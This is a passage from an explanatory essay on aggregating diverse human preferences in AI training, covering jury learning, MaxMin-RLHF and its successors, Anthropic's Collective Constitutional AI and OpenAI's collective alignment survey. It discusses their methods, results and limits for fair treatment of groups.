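Jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose predicted votes decide a case, requires information about who the raters are. Gordon and colleagues built it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The system combines a language model, which reads the comment, with the kind of software that predicts how much a customer will like a film.

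A model that made one prediction for everybody missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' groups, such as race, sex and politics, reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual rating histories, as the jury system does, reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from the individual histories. The errors for Asian and Black raters also became more equal, going from 0.83 and 1.12 points with the single prediction to 0.62 and 0.65 with the jury system.

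To classify a comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the developer's specification, averages the predicted ratings in each, and uses the median jury. It can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. If the current 12-seat jury finds a comment acceptable, with $p_k$ seats for group $k$ and a predicted rating of $s_k$ from that group, the system solves

$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p^*_k = 12, \quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p^*_k s_k > 1$$

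Suppose a jury has six women, who would rate a comment 1.4 on average, and six men, who would rate it 0.5. The jury's average is 0.95, and the comment stays up. With seven women and five men, the average is 1.03, and the comment comes down. A user whose comment was removed could learn from this that replacing one woman with a man would have kept it up.

Developers can also vary the jury by subject, such as by adding women when a comment is about women's rights. Gordon and colleagues analysed 16 juries in the test with online moderators. The juries tended to change decisions on the more disputed comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time on comments whose classification changed, and 37% on the rest.

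Gordon and colleagues call their method a form of procedural justice and don't promise fair outcomes. They acknowledge that if a developer picks racist jurors, the classifier will be racist. But they argue that every classifier already has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, and in their dataset that jury was 74% white. They want developers to publish their juries so that people can object. This is a good argument for toxicity classifiers, where the people a comment insults are a plausible jury. A chatbot answers questions on all kinds of subjects, and for most questions it is much less obvious who should be on the jury.

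### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues keep every group involved and change what the chatbot maximises. They first prove a limit on what a single reward model can do for group $u$:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The left side is the distance between the parameters fitted to everyone and those that suit the group. On the right, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the features. Other things being equal, the minimum distance is 1.8 times as large for a group with 10% of the data as for one with 50%.

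One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters in two groups with opposite tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large, which is worse than random guessing.

Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. In the tests it sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. The chatbot then maximises the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

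$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the 70–30 example, suppose each group's preferred answer is worth 1 to it and the other answer 0. Ignoring the penalty, the chatbot now gives A half the time and B half the time. It would do the same if the groups split 99 to 1, so each person in a tiny group has far more influence than each person in a large one. If there were also a compromise answer worth 0.6 to both groups, the chatbot would always give it, just as the maximin rule picked the smaller loan.

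The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the model before this training.

| Pair of groups | Group | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| First | Minority | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| Second | Majority | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Second | Minority | 46% | 54% | 56% |
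| Third | Majority | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Third | Minority | 45% | 53% | 56% |

With ten-to-one data, all three minorities did slightly worse than if the developer had skipped the training. MaxMin helped them without making the majorities worse off. However, it learned from an even split of raters, so it is fairer to compare it with the 1:1 column, where balancing the data alone gives the minorities much of the benefit. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, and GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judge.

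It is also hard to say which group is worst off. Pairwise choices determine only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would leave every prediction about that group unchanged, but the algorithm might stop treating it as the worst off. The ratings don't determine how to put different people's satisfaction on one scale, so developers who use the method must decide that themselves.

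### Later versions of the method

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found a more practical weakness in MaxMin. They repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin brought the groups close to parity only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. A smaller minority supplied too few ratings to train its reward model well, so the chatbot was trained on a poor estimate of what that minority wanted.

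Their solution starts from the fact that groups agree about many things. They write each group's parameters as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where $B$ is a matrix of traits learned from everybody's ratings, and $w_u$ is the group's own weighting of those traits. If the reward model uses 1,000 features and $B$ reduces them to 10 traits, the minority's few ratings have to determine only 10 numbers instead of 1,000. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin. It should help least where a minority cares about something that nobody else does, because the other groups' ratings then contain little information about that trait.

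Concentrating on the worst-off group can also leave that group worse off than a softer rule would. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining groups' rewards. In one test, maximising the lowest reward gave an equality index of 0.99, where 1 is perfect equality, but the worst-served group scored about 0.28. A softer rule gave an index of 0.97, and that group scored 0.31. A developer who looked only at the equality index would have chosen the first rule, even though it served the worst-off group less well.

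Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) try to avoid this in *APPA* by giving every group some weight and increasing it for groups that have fallen behind:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}$$

Here $h_g$ is a running average of the group's past rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. If one group has averaged 0.8 and another 0.6, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The weights are recalculated at every step, so the second group's weight shrinks as it catches up. Compared with plain averaging, the method improved the worst group's result by up to 28%, and in most tests it gave better overall results than maximising the lowest reward. But the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the task was to reproduce another model's predictions of how countries or American demographic groups answer survey questions.

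All these methods deal with disagreement between raters, but not with prejudice the raters share, which would enter every group's reward model. *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a separate correction for shared biases, but its tests with real raters covered only a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. According to the paper, no known public dataset identifies individual raters and also marks answers by sex or race, so its tests for those biases used deliberately planted prejudice. The methods have also had little effect on the chatbots people use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers had not yet applied this kind of work to any widely available model.

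### Principles from a thousand Americans

Asking the public for written principles avoids some of the problems with ratings, because people can read what they are agreeing to. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, tried this in the United States in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

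Anthropic already trained its models with a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In part of the training, a language model, instead of human raters, picks which of two answers better follows a principle. The researchers wanted to replace Anthropic's list with one from the public.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, sex, income and region. They could not match by race using the recruitment company's data. They accepted only people who had both read and talked about generative AI, because others had given too many useless answers in a trial. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added over a thousand more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not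 meet, 275 statements remained.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 99% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller group scores 0.59, although about 85% of all participants agree with it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to choose the response that was, for example, most respectful. The final list had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution.

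*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' acceptance rates partly answers this, since a statement fails if either group mostly rejects it, but it protects only the two groups that Polis finds. If wheelchair users are 2% of each group and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 and passes easily. The researchers could not check for such cases because they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, for privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone.

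The cut-off also favours principles vague enough for everyone to accept. Two of the starting statements called for the AI to put the needs of marginalised communities first and to correct historical injustices in its decisions, but neither is among the 75 principles. The list does include being "fair and impartial" and treating everyone equally well, but a lender could claim to do this whether it used demographic parity or equal opportunity. When principles conflict, the model has to balance them itself, and Huang and colleagues agree that such trade-offs need much more human input.

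### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Using the public's principles barely reduced the model's ability. People found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, but preferred it only about 53% of the time (a gap of 22 points on a scale that works like chess ratings).

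Huang and colleagues stress the bias result. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, sex and race. The difference was largest for disability, perhaps because the public's principles include understanding people with disabilities. However, all the scores come from one pair of models, and anything that made the public's model more cautious in general could have lowered all nine bias scores together.

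The public's model showed some sign of such caution. When the researchers gave both models questions from American opinion surveys, its answers resembled Americans' answers less than those of Anthropic's model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer surveys as they would. A model can therefore follow people's principles for AI without sharing their opinions.

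### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's existing document on how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

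People agreed about 80% of the time with the rankings of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, objectivity and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average could hide a group that the Spec serves badly, since it would also be 80% if nine people in ten agreed 85% of the time and the tenth only 35%. The model had also learned from human preferences during training, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec.

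OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher separately read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, including clearer wording where people already agreed with the intention, and postponed others. It rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. Reviewers also considered risks that participants had not, such as large-scale political manipulation. The higher a rule stood in the Model Spec's order of authority, the less likely OpenAI was to change it. LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025),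 says that the update concerned guidelines for political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it does not appear to have published a second survey.

### Stereotype tests and real decisions

Agreement on fairness in such a survey, or a better score on BBQ, is weak evidence of how a model would treat loan or job applicants. BBQ uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, a model might be told that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both took a computer course, then asked which of them struggled. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and naming the 70-year-old counts as bias. A model can therefore improve its score by answering more often that the question can't be settled.

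A lender has to decide every application. Its model has plenty of information about each person but may make more mistakes about some groups than others. BBQ cannot measure wrongful loan refusals or who gets a job interview, because it contains no repayment records or CVs. The CV tests by Karvonen and Marks also suggest that good behaviour in simple tests may not carry over to more detailed ones, since instructions against bias worked on short prompts but failed once the researchers added an employer's details. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their tests. They cite published criticism of bias benchmarks and say that none of their tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution.

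*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires the reward model to satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness. This addresses bias in the ratings more directly than a principle about impartiality does. But a developer would still have to choose among the metrics, and a reward model that treats groups equally when scoring a chatbot's answers doesn't guarantee equal error rates when a bank uses the chatbot to assess its own applicants.

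The companies also kept control of most of the process. Anthropic's researchers and their partners chose whom to recruit, which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to word the result. OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept. Both are open about this. Huang and colleagues say they fixed their moderation rules in advance, had several people merge the statements independently, changed the wording as little as possible and published the votes so that critics can redo the selection. OpenAI also released its data, and admits that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate enough. These steps address the suspicion that the companies secretly picked the results they liked, but participants, like Amsterdam's claimants, still had no power to insist on a change.

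OpenAI's other reply is that no single set of defaults will suit everyone, so it also lets users personalise their chatbots and may one day offer several sets of defaults. These options would let the 30% who prefer answer B have it, but they don't help a job applicant, because the recruiter chooses the chatbot's settings.
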